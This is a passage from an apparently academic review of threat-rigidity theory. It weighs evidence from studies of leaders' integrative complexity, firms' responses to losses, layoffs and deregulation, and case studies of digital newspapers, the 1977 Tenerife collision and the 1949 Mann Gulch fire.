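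The comparison includes only two wars, and all five crises were threatening, so it shows more about how crises ended than about how threat affects people. Simple thinking may have helped cause the wars, or leaders who had already decided to fight may have stopped qualifying what they said. Later work extended the pattern but did not settle which explanation is right. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, scored speeches at the United Nations over nearly 30 years and found that Israeli and Arab speeches became markedly simpler in the months before major wars in the Middle East.

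Robert E. Lee's records show the same person under different degrees of threat. His average score fell from 4.60 at Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania as his army weakened, then rose above its earlier levels once he had decided to surrender. The timing fits the theory well, but Lee is only one general, and exhaustion could have had the same effect as threat.

### Thinking or strategy

Simple messages may also be deliberate. Tetlock argued that a leader might simplify a statement to show firmness to an opponent, or add qualifications to seem reasonable. Opposition politicians attacking a government usually speak more simply than the ministers defending it, and election speeches are often simpler than parliamentary ones. Assistants may write some of a leader's words, but Suedfeld and colleagues think this matters little because leaders closely shape their important statements.

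If leaders simplify their public statements only for effect, their private papers should stay complex. Five studies compared public and private documents. Two found a difference, and three did not. The comparison is also imperfect because eminent people may expect historians to read their diaries.

Better evidence comes from people with no opponent to impress. Students wrote less complex passages when exposed to noise, and complexity also fell among novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association during periods of acute social stress. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, suggested that a drop in an opposing government's complexity may give warning of an attack. Such a drop seems unlikely to be a pose, because a government planning a surprise attack has good reason to sound open to compromise. But that government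 has also already decided to attack, which could simplify its messages even without stress.

Guttieri, Suedfeld and Wallace analysed documents from President Kennedy's inner circle during the Cuban missile crisis. They found that the complexity of members' thinking rose as they recognized how serious the problem was, then fell as their options narrowed. The president and his brother Robert did not show this fall. They alone in the group knew of a secret agreement to trade the Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey, so they could see a way out. Two people are a small sample, but the contrast resembles the one between people who expect to cope with a threat and people who don't.

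Suedfeld's "cognitive manager" model would explain this rise and fall. In this model, people think in more complex ways about important and difficult problems, as long as they have the energy and time. A threat that makes a problem more important should therefore increase complexity at first, whereas threat-rigidity theory predicts a decrease.

The most direct evidence on how the gravity of a threat affects leaders supports Suedfeld's model. In *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison (2023) studied the leaders of three great powers and found lower complexity in crises that began with violence, but higher complexity when a country faced grave damage or a threat to its existence. In a dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison (2024) used automated scoring to study American, British and Russian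 or Soviet leaders since the 19th century. Lower complexity was associated with more hostility, heavier reliance on violence and more deaths, but did not significantly predict who started the violence. The automated scores are probably noisy, since Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, found that automated scoring was enough less accurate to justify slower human scoring when the aim is to predict how a crisis will end.

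Of the two group-level claims, the claim that threat restricts information has better support, mostly from studies of small teams that communicated less and shared less of what they knew. Subordinates seem to defer more under threat, but the evidence on whether leaders stop listening to them is contradictory. For heads of government, even the claim about information is doubtful, because the gravest threats were associated with more complex messages. DeBode and colleagues ask researchers to specify which threats produce rigidity, and Morrison's contrast between violent and grave threats is a good reason to do so.

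The studies of Kamphuis's civilians and the naval trainees do not show whether threatened groups go back to what they have learned best. The civilians had no practised way of planning a military evacuation, and practice could not have helped the trainees judge which checkerboard was whiter.

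## Studies of firms facing decline, loss or competition

Firms have the long-practised routines that these teams lacked, so they should be better for testing whether people under threat return to what they know. They also keep records, so researchers can follow them through bad years. However, most of this research is about whether poor results make firms take more or fewer risks, because two older theories predict that they will take more.

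### Why losses might make a firm bolder

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. They judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. Suppose a manager can either accept a loss of $50 million or take an even chance of losing $100 million or nothing. The average loss is the same, but Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that the weight people give a loss grows roughly as its size to the power of 0.88. A loss of 50 then has a weight of 31, and a loss of 100 a weight of 58. An even chance of the larger loss counts as 29, slightly less than the certain loss, so the manager gambles. With gains, the same curve leads people to choose the certain sum.

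The behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, makes a similar prediction. Managers compare their results with an aspiration level, a target based on the firm's own past or on its competitors. They keep their existing practices while the firm meets the target and look for a solution when it falls short, and that search may lead to change.

Threat-rigidity theory predicts the opposite if managers see the same poor results as a threat. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) say the disagreement depends on whether managers see a gap they can repair or a danger to the firm's survival. They also mention a simpler explanation for caution from the psychologist Lola Lopes, which is that people who want security may think of bold options and turn them down. A firm may therefore avoid risk without being rigid.

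Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies in which performance below the aspiration level affected how much risk firms took. Worse performance went with more risk-taking in four of them and, contrary to the researchers' predictions, with less in the other two. A later meta-analysis, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, combined 259 findings from 154 studies and still found that firms' responses varied widely. The evidence that poor performance makes firms search for solutions was stronger than the evidence that it makes them change. This seems to count against the claim that threat restricts information, although researchers often measure search by spending on research and development, which reveals little about whom managers consult.

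Many researchers have assumed that the same conditions lead firms both to take risks and to change. *Disentangling risk* (Kacperczyk, 2015) traces this assumption to scholars who used prospect theory's account of losses to explain how firms respond to poor results. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that threatened firms fall back on familiar behavior, which can be very risky, as Facit's commitment to mechanical calculators was. Finding that firms take more or fewer risks after losses therefore neither refutes nor confirms the theory.

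### Missing a target or facing bankruptcy

Managers seem to hold both views of risk. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared executives' ideas about risk with those of decision theory. The executives agreed that a firm missing its targets has more reason to take risks, but they also thought risks more justified when the firm had enough assets to stay in control of its future.

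In 1992, March and Shapira turned this into a model with two reference points, the firm's target (its "aspiration level") and the survival point, below which it fails. Managers attend to one at a time. When they focus on the target, they take more risks the further the firm falls below it. When they focus on survival, they take fewer risks the closer the firm comes to failure. Suppose a firm wants a 10% return and would go bankrupt at −10%, and its managers focus on whichever point is nearer. At a return of 6%, they will take risks to reach the target, and at −6% they will protect what they have left.

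Audia and Greve tested a version of this model on 11 Japanese shipbuilders, using records from 1974 to 1995. They expected managers of large firms to keep thinking about the target after managers of small firms had begun to worry about survival, because a large firm can survive more bad years. The firms ranged in size from 538 employees to 78,104 at Mitsubishi. Audia and Greve measured risk by how much each firm expanded its factories. Expansion is risky in shipbuilding because it is hard to reverse and demand fluctuates widely.

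As their return on equity fell below its recent level, small shipbuilders bought less machinery and large ones bought more. A further drop of ten percentage points would leave the smallest firm with an estimated 7% less machinery at the end of the year, and the largest with about 31% more. The effect changes direction at roughly 1,600 employees for machinery and about 6,600 for factory expansion as a whole, which includes buildings and workers. The pattern was weaker when return on assets was used instead, and large firms' overall expansion then did not respond reliably to poor results. Doing worse than other shipbuilders made no difference on any measure.

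These results fit the model well, but they are weaker evidence of rigidity. Audia and Greve found that expansion added significantly to the debts of small firms but not of large ones, so the small firms may have been right to hold back. The researchers controlled for cash flow, so a shortage of money is a less likely explanation, but managers with enough cash can still hold back out of prudence. Adding shipyard capacity may also be a shipbuilder's most familiar response. If so, the large firms that bought machinery as their returns fell were the ones relying on a well-learned response.

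Experiments can test the shift in attention more directly, because researchers can decide what people focus on. *Aspirations or survival* describes four randomized studies of this kind. In the first, people focusing on a target chose a risky option more often when they were below it than above it, as the model predicts.

### Losing money or losing control

Another proposal, which William Ocasio made in 1995, is that prospect theory applies when people know the odds of a risky choice, and threat-rigidity theory when they don't. A firm deciding whether to settle a lawsuit may have a fair idea of its chances in court, while a firm whose whole market is being transformed may not know which outcomes are possible.

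George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, developed this idea in 2006. They argued that prospect theory describes responses to a loss of resources, such as money, while threat rigidity describes responses to a loss of control over events. They applied this to whether organizations conform to what others in their field consider legitimate:

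| What is at stake | Managers expect a loss | Managers expect a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | They depart from convention: a university that may lose funding adopts new budgeting practices | They conform: cities copy the civil service rules of more established cities |
| Control | They conform: activist organizations adopt the structures their supporters expect | They depart from convention: finance professionals form associations to govern their field |

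The examples come from earlier studies and illustrate the argument without testing it. They also show that conforming is not the same as being rigid, because an activist group that adopts the structures its supporters expect may be doing something it has never done before.

Managers often see both kinds of loss at once. In the surveys that George and colleagues review, ratings of the two correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so they shared roughly a quarter to a third of their variation. When managers can't tell which kind they face, George and colleagues expect them to make a real change of one kind and a symbolic gesture of the other. A researcher who looked only at the gesture would misjudge the organization. George and colleagues also concede that when losses and uncertainty are extreme, prospect theory's predictions resemble those of threat rigidity.

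Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber tested the distinction in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001). They separately measured the aspects of threat that belong to each theory, then compared a model in which threats lead directly to certain actions with one in which the response also depends on the organization's characteristics. Threats, but not opportunities, had the effects that earlier research had predicted, both directly and in combination with those characteristics.

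This is some of the better evidence that the theories can be reconciled, because the researchers didn't assume that every threat is alike. The failure with opportunities matters less for threat rigidity than for the larger scheme, because Staw and colleagues never explained how organizations respond to opportunities, and George and colleagues had to infer this from the rest of the theory. As with the theory's predictions for groups, researchers have to measure the kind of threat beforehand, or any response will fit the theory.

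### Selling a failed acquisition

In *Prospect Theory, Behavioral Theory, and the Threat-Rigidity Thesis* (2007), Katsuhiko Shimizu combined the three theories to explain when firms sell businesses they had bought. He followed acquired units over time to see whether their owners kept or sold them, and concluded that no single theory could explain the decisions.

According to De Schryver's *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, Shimizu treated divestment as a risk and assumed that prospect theory always applies, so worse results should always push managers toward divesting. The behavioral theory of the firm adds to this push when losses are small, while threat rigidity counteracts it when losses are large. Divestment should therefore become more common as results worsen, but at a decreasing rate. Shimizu found this pattern in his sample of listed American firms.

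De Schryver objects that Staw and colleagues meant their theory to cover any threat, not only very large losses. Managers of a firm in no danger of bankruptcy may still feel threatened when they miss a target. He also doubts that prospect theory describes managers. Participants in the original experiments read descriptions of gambles and had to choose, whereas managers learn about risks through experience and can usually wait. Later experiments found that people take different risks when they learn the odds from experience. Bromiley and Rau (2022), in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, also question how researchers have applied prospect theory to firms' strategies.

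A tapering curve is also a fairly weak test, since firms with the largest losses may have already sold whatever they could, or may find no buyers. And selling a business isn't always the less familiar choice. A study that counted closures as bold would have scored Facit's closure of its other product lines as flexibility.

### Creativity during layoffs

If threat makes employees rely on familiar routines, they should produce fewer new ideas. Amabile and Conti were able to test this because they had already surveyed an American electronics company in January 1993, about four months before its chairman announced that it would cut its workforce by 12% to 15%. The company had over 30,000 employees. Amabile and Conti surveyed it again in the middle of the cuts, as they ended, and five months later. In all, 754 employees took part, with a different random sample each time. They rated statements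 about their work from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true):

| Average rating | January 1993 (before) | July 1994 (during) | December 1994 (end) | May 1995 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Productivity | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| Freedom in one's work | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Encouragement from the organization | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
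| Support from the work group | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |

Creativity ratings fell by almost 0.6 standard deviations during the cuts and were still below their original level five months after the cuts ended, although productivity had recovered. The company's records partly support these ratings. The workforce shrank by 15% over the two years of the downsizing, while the number of inventions employees reported fell by 24%, or about 11% per person. Patent applications fell by only 12%, but they take a long time to prepare and would reflect earlier work.

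Employees who expected further cuts, or whose work groups had broken up, rated creativity lower. Past cuts in an employee's own department did not predict creativity. This fits a theory of threat, which concerns harm that people expect. But the three measures of downsizing together explained only 4% of the variation in creativity.

Amabile and Conti concluded that downsizing reduced creativity by worsening the work environment, because downsizing no longer predicted creativity once they controlled for the environment. However, the same employees rated both the environment and creativity in the same questionnaire, and demoralized employees may rate everything lower. Average creativity could also have fallen without anyone becoming less creative, if creative people were more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues study how employees' creativity influences whether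 they survive a downsizing in *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*.

Amabile and Conti used threat-rigidity theory to explain their predictions but did not test its mechanisms. They suggested that later research could test whether centralized control reduces employees' sense of freedom and whether restricted information makes them feel less encouraged. Their figures allow a rough check of the first suggestion. Employees' sense of freedom fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, less than half as much as creativity, and recovered completely. This suggests that any constriction of control was modest and short-lived, at least in people's daily work. The figures do not show who made the decisions at the top of the company.

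The interviews suggest a different explanation, that employees may have been capable of new ideas but thought it unwise to propose any. One employee said that people avoided risks because they worried about being laid off, and another said that everyone was trying to look good to protect their job.

### Court rulings and the loss of knowledge

Comparing struggling firms with healthy ones has a basic weakness, because bad management can cause both poor results and rigid behavior. Asija and Ringov avoided this problem in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (2025) by studying a threat that managers had not caused.

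The threat came from changes in American law. *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure* explains that the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine allows a court to stop someone from taking a new job where they could not help using their former employer's secrets, even if they never signed an agreement not to compete. When a state's courts reject the doctrine, firms in that state are more likely to lose knowledge to competitors.

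Courts in 14 states rejected the doctrine at different times. Asija and Ringov followed listed American manufacturers from 1991 to 2015, so they could compare firms in a state that had rejected it with firms elsewhere over the same period. If a measure of R&D activity fell from 10 to 7 in the affected state and from 10 to 9 in other states, the ruling's estimated effect would be a fall of 2, because the measure would presumably have fallen by 1 anyway. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

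They found that the rulings reduced what they call R&D dynamism, roughly how much a firm's R&D changes over time. The effect was larger in firms that faced more competition, and smaller in firms that had spare money or were better at absorbing outside knowledge.

The study is good evidence that the rulings changed how firms behaved, but managers may have responded to incentives rather than to a feeling of threat. A project is worth less if a competitor can hire away the people who know about it, so even a calm manager would have reason to cut back after a state rejected the doctrine. *Does Knowledge Protection Benefit Shareholders?* (2018) examined the same kind of rulings and found that share prices rose when a state adopted the doctrine and fell when it rejected it. Protection also increased firms' investment in knowledge.

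Rigidity and incentives both predict most of the differences between firms, so those differences don't show which explanation is right. A leak does more harm when a firm has many competitors, and a firm that is good at absorbing outside knowledge has more to gain when other firms' employees can move freely. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether managers consulted fewer people after a ruling, or whether they avoided new projects even when those were as easy to protect as the old ones.

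### Success as a cause of persistence

Firms also persist with old strategies because those strategies have worked. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied 25 American airlines and 125 trucking companies before and after the government deregulated their industries, in 1978 and 1980 respectively. Regulation had limited price competition and kept new firms out, so deregulation made many old strategies obsolete. They measured each company's persistence by how little seven indicators of its strategy, such as marketing costs per mile, varied during the next five years.

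The companies that had been most profitable before deregulation changed least afterwards. Each additional standard deviation of earlier profitability was associated with 0.83 standard deviations more persistence among airlines and 0.24 among trucking companies. Deregulation threatened all of these companies to some extent, but the weaker ones presumably had more to fear. If threat were the main cause of persistence, one would expect the weaker companies to have persisted more.

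Persistent companies also suffered larger declines in profitability, although the effect was only marginally significant among truckers. Part of this may be regression to the mean, because exceptionally successful companies tend to do less well later regardless of their actions. The analysis of these declines didn't control for earlier profitability. Among truckers, past success was much more closely related to the later decline than persistence was.

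Audia and colleagues then created a similar situation in the laboratory by asking 168 business students to run a simulated mobile-phone company for 13 rounds. They gave some students better advice at the start, so that some did well and others poorly. For the first eight rounds, the way to grow was to expand advertising and the sales force aggressively. Then the simulated government deregulated the industry and growth slowed, so the best strategies became cutting prices and forming alliances.

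The more successful students were more likely to keep expanding advertising and sales after the change, and those who kept expanding lost more profit. The successful students were also more confident and set higher goals. Students could use the company's money to buy reports at $25,000 each, including reports from executives who had criticized the company's decisions. Successful students bought about as many reports as the others but fewer from critics, so their success led them to restrict one important kind of information.

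In the experiment, the researchers made students successful by advising them which strategies would work. These students may have persisted partly because they trusted the advice, which nobody had told them to stop following. Still, the experiment and the airline and trucking records together strongly suggest that persistence alone is not evidence of threat rigidity.

Failure can also lead people to persist without the process that Staw and colleagues described. In Staw's research on escalating commitment, people who had chosen a losing course kept to it partly because they did not want to admit their mistake. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five fast-growing Australian firms in *Managerial autism* and suggested that rigidity may help cause a crisis as well as result from one.

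### Inferring the process from the result

Most of these studies measure what firms did and infer how their managers decided. When a firm buys less machinery or changes its R&D less, the researchers conclude that threat led managers to consider less information and centralize control. But the same result could come from prudence, weaker incentives, overconfidence or a lack of buyers.

Disagreement between managers can also cause inaction. In De Schryver's example, one manager wants a return of 10% and another is satisfied with 5%. When the firm earns 7%, the first wants to take risks and the second sees no need. They may postpone the decision until results improve or get worse, and more information won't necessarily help, because each may rely on different figures. The firm looks rigid to an outsider, although neither manager has restricted information or taken control.

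De Schryver concludes that no simple test can decide between threat-rigidity theory and the behavioral theory of the firm, because researchers can't directly observe some of the processes. He suggests studying what people in the organization say and do. A decision imposed by one person would support threat rigidity, while a negotiated agreement would support the behavioral theory. This would be better than inferring how decisions are made from factory expansion, but an imposed decision may not be a response to the threat, since the manager may have been just as dominant before it.

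Even deciding which results count as rigid can be difficult. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied the entire carburetor industry over twenty years and found that established firms produced a burst of innovation after a threatening new technology appeared. They see this as evidence that firms respond to threats actively and inventively. But a firm that responds by improving its carburetors is also staying with what it knows, so the classification depends on whether the researcher asks how inventive the firm was or how far it moved from its usual business.

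Questionnaires measure the process more directly, since researchers can ask people whether managers share less information or have taken over more decisions. But junior employees may not know whom senior managers consult. Someone who dislikes how a crisis is going may also report more threat, less information and tighter control all at once, so the three would correlate even if the organization had not changed. Martins's survey in Brazil is open to this objection. Amabile and Conti's is less so, because they had ratings from before the downsizing and could compare their ratings with figures on inventions.

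In their 2025 review, DeBode and colleagues similarly found that researchers have used the theory in many areas of management for more than four decades but have done little to develop it and have often neglected its assumptions. They want future studies to establish the conditions under which the theory holds and to follow its effects over time at more than one level. Asija and Ringov's study shows how much a well-chosen external event can improve the evidence about causes, but researchers still need records of how managers made their decisions.

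A stronger test would use records that firms already keep, such as e-mails, meeting minutes and spending limits, to compare their behavior before and after a sudden external threat. Researchers could see whether managers consulted fewer people, whether decisions moved up the hierarchy, and whether the firm returned to an earlier strategy. They would also need the same records from similar firms that did not face the threat. Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers is a step toward such a test because it separates how much money firms committed to a new business from whether they changed how they worked.

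## Case studies of Tenerife, Mann Gulch and the newspaper industry

In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert studied eight newspaper organizations as they moved into digital publishing. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes through which it uses those investments. Most studies of firms combine the two.

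Gilbert found that seeing digital media as a threat reduced resource rigidity but increased routine rigidity. Suppose a publisher that feels threatened raises its spending on a website from $500,000 to $5 million, but puts the print editors in charge, fills the site with that morning's paper and has the print sales staff sell the advertisements. It is investing far more while working much as it did before. At the newspapers that felt threatened, authority became more concentrated, managers experimented less, and they relied more on what the organization already had. Staw and colleagues predicted a similar response, except that they expected threatened organizations to cut costs.

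Gilbert's distinction may explain some of the disagreement among statistical studies of firms. This publisher would count as bold in a study that measured spending but rigid in one that measured how its staff worked.

The publisher seems to face a dilemma, because the fear that makes it invest in digital publishing also makes it spend the money badly. Gilbert's answer was to put the new business in a separate unit. The parent's managers can then remain worried enough to pay for it, while the people running it, who have money and no print edition to defend, can treat digital publishing as an opportunity. But a separate unit may also hire people who have never worked in print, and they would bring different routines regardless of how threatened they felt. The success of separate units therefore does not prove that the difference came from how people perceived digital publishing.

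Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors later repeated the study with German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies. Their results only partly supported Gilbert's, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of the work by the business school ESCP. The researchers could not explain the companies' behavior with a single scale from threat to opportunity, so they considered separately whether managers expected a loss or a gain and how much control managers felt they had.

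Managers who expected a loss committed money only when they felt moderately in control. Perhaps those who feel powerless think spending is pointless, while those who feel fully in control think it is unnecessary. Expecting a gain could also lead managers to commit money if they felt in control. Gilbert had argued that a perceived threat was both necessary and sufficient for this, and the findings contradict both claims. They gave more support to his advice about separate units. These units developed their own identity and a sense of freedom, which led their managers to expect gains and feel in control, and this encouraged experiments.

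The replication also used case studies, and because its scheme combines two expectations with several levels of control, there are few companies in each combination. The scheme is still a better guide than Gilbert's version because it explains companies that his cannot.

### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport in the Canary Islands forced airliners to divert to Los Rodeos, a smaller airport on Tenerife. Two of them were Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan Am. By the time they could leave, fog had covered the airport, and both had to taxi along the runway. The KLM captain turned his aircraft around at the far end and began his takeoff while the Pan Am jet was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people, including everyone on the KLM aircraft, according to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*. Sixty-one people on the Pan Am jet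 survived.

As part of his 1990 analysis of the accident, the organizational theorist Karl Weick suggested that the captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, went back under stress to a routine from the flight simulator and left without waiting for clearance from the tower. The captain was KLM's chief flight instructor, and in a simulator the instructor plays the controller and gives the takeoff clearance himself, or clearances are skipped. Weick relied on *Regression Under Stress to First Learned Behavior*, a 1959 experiment in which Richard Barthol and Nani Ku reported that people who had learned two ways of doing something went back, under stress, to the one they had learned first.

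Barthol and Ku's finding does not fit the case well. Veldhuyzen van Zanten must have learned to wait for a real controller's clearance long before he taught anyone in a simulator, so a return to his first-learned response should have kept him on the ground. Weick's argument works only if years of instructing had made the simulator routine the stronger one, which is possible but hard to establish. According to the encyclopedia article *Tenerife airport disaster*, the captain had 11,700 flight hours. If his flights averaged three hours, he had taken part in nearly 4,000 real takeoffs, almost all of them presumably with clearance.

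The Spanish investigators themselves remarked that the captain's long service as an instructor had made him less familiar with ordinary route flying, and that simulated takeoffs often happen without clearance, but they left this out of their conclusions. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) lists the captain's actions as the "fundamental cause". He took off without clearance, did not obey an instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and told his flight engineer that the other aircraft had gone. The investigators explained these actions by pointing to his growing tension, the changing weather and two overlapping radio messages.

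The cockpit recording is the best test of Weick's idea. NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* reproduces a lightly edited transcript. After turning the aircraft around, the captain began to add power, and his first officer, Klaas Meurs, warned him that they had no clearance. The captain throttled back, said he knew, and told Meurs to ask for it. So shortly before the fatal takeoff, under much the same stress, he knew he needed permission from the tower.

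A crew needs two clearances, one for its route and one for takeoff. The tower now gave KLM the route clearance, which included the word "takeoff", and the captain started down the runway while Meurs was still reading it back. The captain may have mistaken it for the takeoff clearance. If so, he was pursuing his goal on a false belief, and would have stopped if he had known that the runway was occupied. Habit could still have played a smaller part, since someone used to simulators might accept any message that sounded roughly like permission to go. The first, interrupted start is perhaps better evidence for habit, because the captain had received no message he could have misunderstood.

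The case more easily fits the claim that threat restricts the information people take in. The controller told KLM to stand by, and Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, but the two transmissions overlapped and caused a loud squeal in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer heard enough to ask whether Pan Am was clear of the runway. The captain answered with an emphatic yes and kept accelerating. He seems to have stopped taking in unwelcome news, although a pilot a few seconds into a takeoff in fog has little attention to spare even when calm.

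The captain's crew also deferred to him. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, says that the copilot had a strong hunch about the other aircraft but mentioned neither the hunch nor the illegal departure. He cites linguists who found that the copilots at Tenerife and in another crash softened their suggestions, and that captains were less likely to act on softened suggestions. Meurs, the copilot, had only 95 hours on the 747 and was sitting beside the airline's chief instructor. Yet he had spoken up clearly the first time, and the flight engineer spoke up during the takeoff itself. Copilots may also defer to their captains just as much on routine flights.

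The accident as a whole has many rival explanations. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the airport had no ground radar, the Pan Am crew missed their assigned turnoff, and the controllers were not always clear. It adds that before the official report appeared, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States each tended to shift the blame elsewhere. The Dutch crew were also under time pressure. According to Road Safety Education Victoria, they faced personal repercussions if they exceeded legal limits on working hours, and they took on enough fuel at Tenerife to avoid refuelling at Las Palmas. This pressure gave the captain a reason to leave early, regardless of his experience teaching in a simulator.

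Weick would have accepted much of this. Psych Safety's *The Vulnerable System*, a summary of his 1990 article, stresses that he did not blame the accident on one arrogant captain. In his account, the diversion interrupted practised routines, the delay made the cockpit, cabin and tower depend more closely on one another, and stress narrowed attention, so that small errors spread quickly. The return to simulator habits is probably the least certain part of this account. Records of the captain's ordinary flights would help to test it. Weick's argument would look stronger if the captain had never started to roll without clearance on calm days, but if he sometimes had, stress would not be needed to explain why he did so at Tenerife.

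### Mann Gulch, 1949

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers parachuted in to fight a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. James Harrison, a local fire guard, joined them. They were walking down the gulch toward the Missouri River when their foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed ahead of them. He turned them around and led them uphill. Minutes later he told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and called them to lie down in the ashes, but none of them did. Thirteen men died. Dodge survived in the patch he had burned, and the other two survivors, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, reached the ridge through a gap in the rock.

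Weick wrote in 1993 that the men at Mann Gulch "threw away their organization along with their tools", meaning that without tools they no longer knew who they were or why they should obey a foreman. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson readers often take from the story, which is that the men would not let go of their tools. Weick claimed only later, in *South Canyon Revisited*, that some of them had resisted dropping their tools, when he compared Mann Gulch with a 1994 fire in Colorado that killed 14 firefighters.

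The evidence from Mann Gulch is mostly against the claim that the men kept their tools, though a few may have kept something. Rothermel (1993) notes in *Mann Gulch Fire* that the official investigators found all the tools within a circle 100 feet across. Sallee and Rumsey testified that people threw away either everything or nothing, and Sallee saw Harrison sitting down with his pack still on. *Stand 3a*, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's guide to the site, states that not all the men responded to Dodge's order to drop their tools and that they may not all have heard it.

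Rothermel, a fire scientist, had a simpler explanation for the deaths, which was that the fire was too fast. He reconstructed the race from testimony, the positions of the bodies and models of how fire spreads:

| Stretch | Distance (yards) | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back to dropping tools | 450 | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| Dropping tools to the escape fire | 240 | 360 | 360 to 610 |
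| Beyond the escape fire, slowest men | 100 | About 400 | 600 to 750 |

Rothermel emphasizes that these are estimates, but they allow a rough check on how much the tools mattered. Weick cites a calculation that the firefighters in Colorado could have moved 15% to 20% faster without packs and tools. The first stretch at Mann Gulch took about eight minutes, so dropping everything at the start might have saved a little over a minute. At 400 feet per minute, the men could have covered about 130 yards in that time, roughly the distance from the escape fire to the rock below the ridge, though they would have climbed that slope more slowly. An earlier order might therefore have saved some of them, but the delay came from not yet knowing how serious the fire was, rather than from a refusal to drop the tools.

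The Colorado fire is a better example of people holding on to equipment. One survivor, Quentin Rhoades, ran about 300 yards uphill before he noticed the saw on his shoulder, and then looked for somewhere to put it where it wouldn't burn. Searchers found one of the dead still holding a saw handle. Habit is a natural explanation, and Weick points out that firefighters train by moving with their tools and almost never practise discarding them and running.

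He gives other reasons why firefighters keep their tools. Equipment is expensive, a firefighter may need a tool to clear the ground for a fire shelter, and someone who sees the person ahead still carrying a saw may conclude that there is no emergency. In a 1996 article, summarized by the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, he listed ten possible reasons, including trust, control, fear of failure and identity. Lack of skill at dropping tools is the closest to habit. Rhoades's behavior with his saw is consistent with unthinking habit, but a man who kept his saw because he expected to need it was acting on a goal.

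### The escape fire

Dodge's escape fire is evidence against the claim that threat always makes people fall back on old responses. Weick, citing Barthol and Ku, wrote that the invention "should not have happened". According to an encyclopedia article on the *Mann Gulch Fire*, Dodge told the review board that he had never heard of anyone lighting such a fire and that it had just seemed "logical". James Fenimore Cooper had described the method in an 1827 novel, but nothing suggests that Dodge knew the book, and most of his experience was in forests, where the method does not work. He lay face down while gusts of hot air almost lifted him off the ground. According to an account on Wildfire Today, he stood up with no burns and his clothes unscorched.

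Weick explains the escape fire as a recombination of things Dodge knew well. A fire needs fuel, so burning the grass first would leave the main fire nothing to burn. The Forest Service also had four guidelines for emergencies: start a backfire if you can, get to the top of a ridge, turn into the fire and work through it, and don't let the fire choose where it hits you. Weick says the escape fire fits all four "if we stretch a bit". On this reading, Dodge relied heavily on what he had learned but did something he had never practised. This doesn't refute threat-rigidity theory, because Staw and colleagues described a general tendency and not a law. But it shows that a person in mortal danger can use prior knowledge to reach a new answer.

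Weick's claim that the other fifteen fell back on flight, "a more overlearned tendency", is less convincing. Running for the ridge followed one of their four guidelines, so it may have been deliberate, and it saved the only two who reached the top unhurt. Fear of fire, like a cockroach's flight from light, probably needs little learning.

The men also lacked the information they needed to understand Dodge's order, which is different from having it and ignoring it under stress. Dodge knew only three of them and had not explained his earlier orders, and the main fire was perhaps 50 yards behind when he struck his match. Sallee and Rumsey thought he was lighting a fire to shield them from the main one. The men had less than 30 seconds to decide, and it was reasonable for them not to lie down in front of the flames on the word of a near stranger.

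Control at Mann Gulch broke down rather than moving upward, as the theory predicts for a group that expects to lose. Weick explains this with Freud's idea that a group's collapse causes panic, rather than the reverse. Sallee and Rumsey, who stayed together, kept their fear in check. But the crew's structure was weak before anyone felt threatened, so the threat may only have exposed an existing problem. Dodge had gone ahead to scout and left his second-in-command to lead, the men had spread out, and one of them had tried to take over.

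Thomas Basbøll has questioned whether Weick correctly read his main source, Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Weick argued that the crew stubbornly believed they faced a "10:00 fire", one they would control by ten the next morning. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), Basbøll replies that smokejumpers at the time used this name for every fire they jumped on. He also quotes Maclean to show that, after about an hour in the gulch, the crew no longer expected to finish by morning. He could find no place where they ignored clues, and at the critical moment the terrain hid the fire from them.

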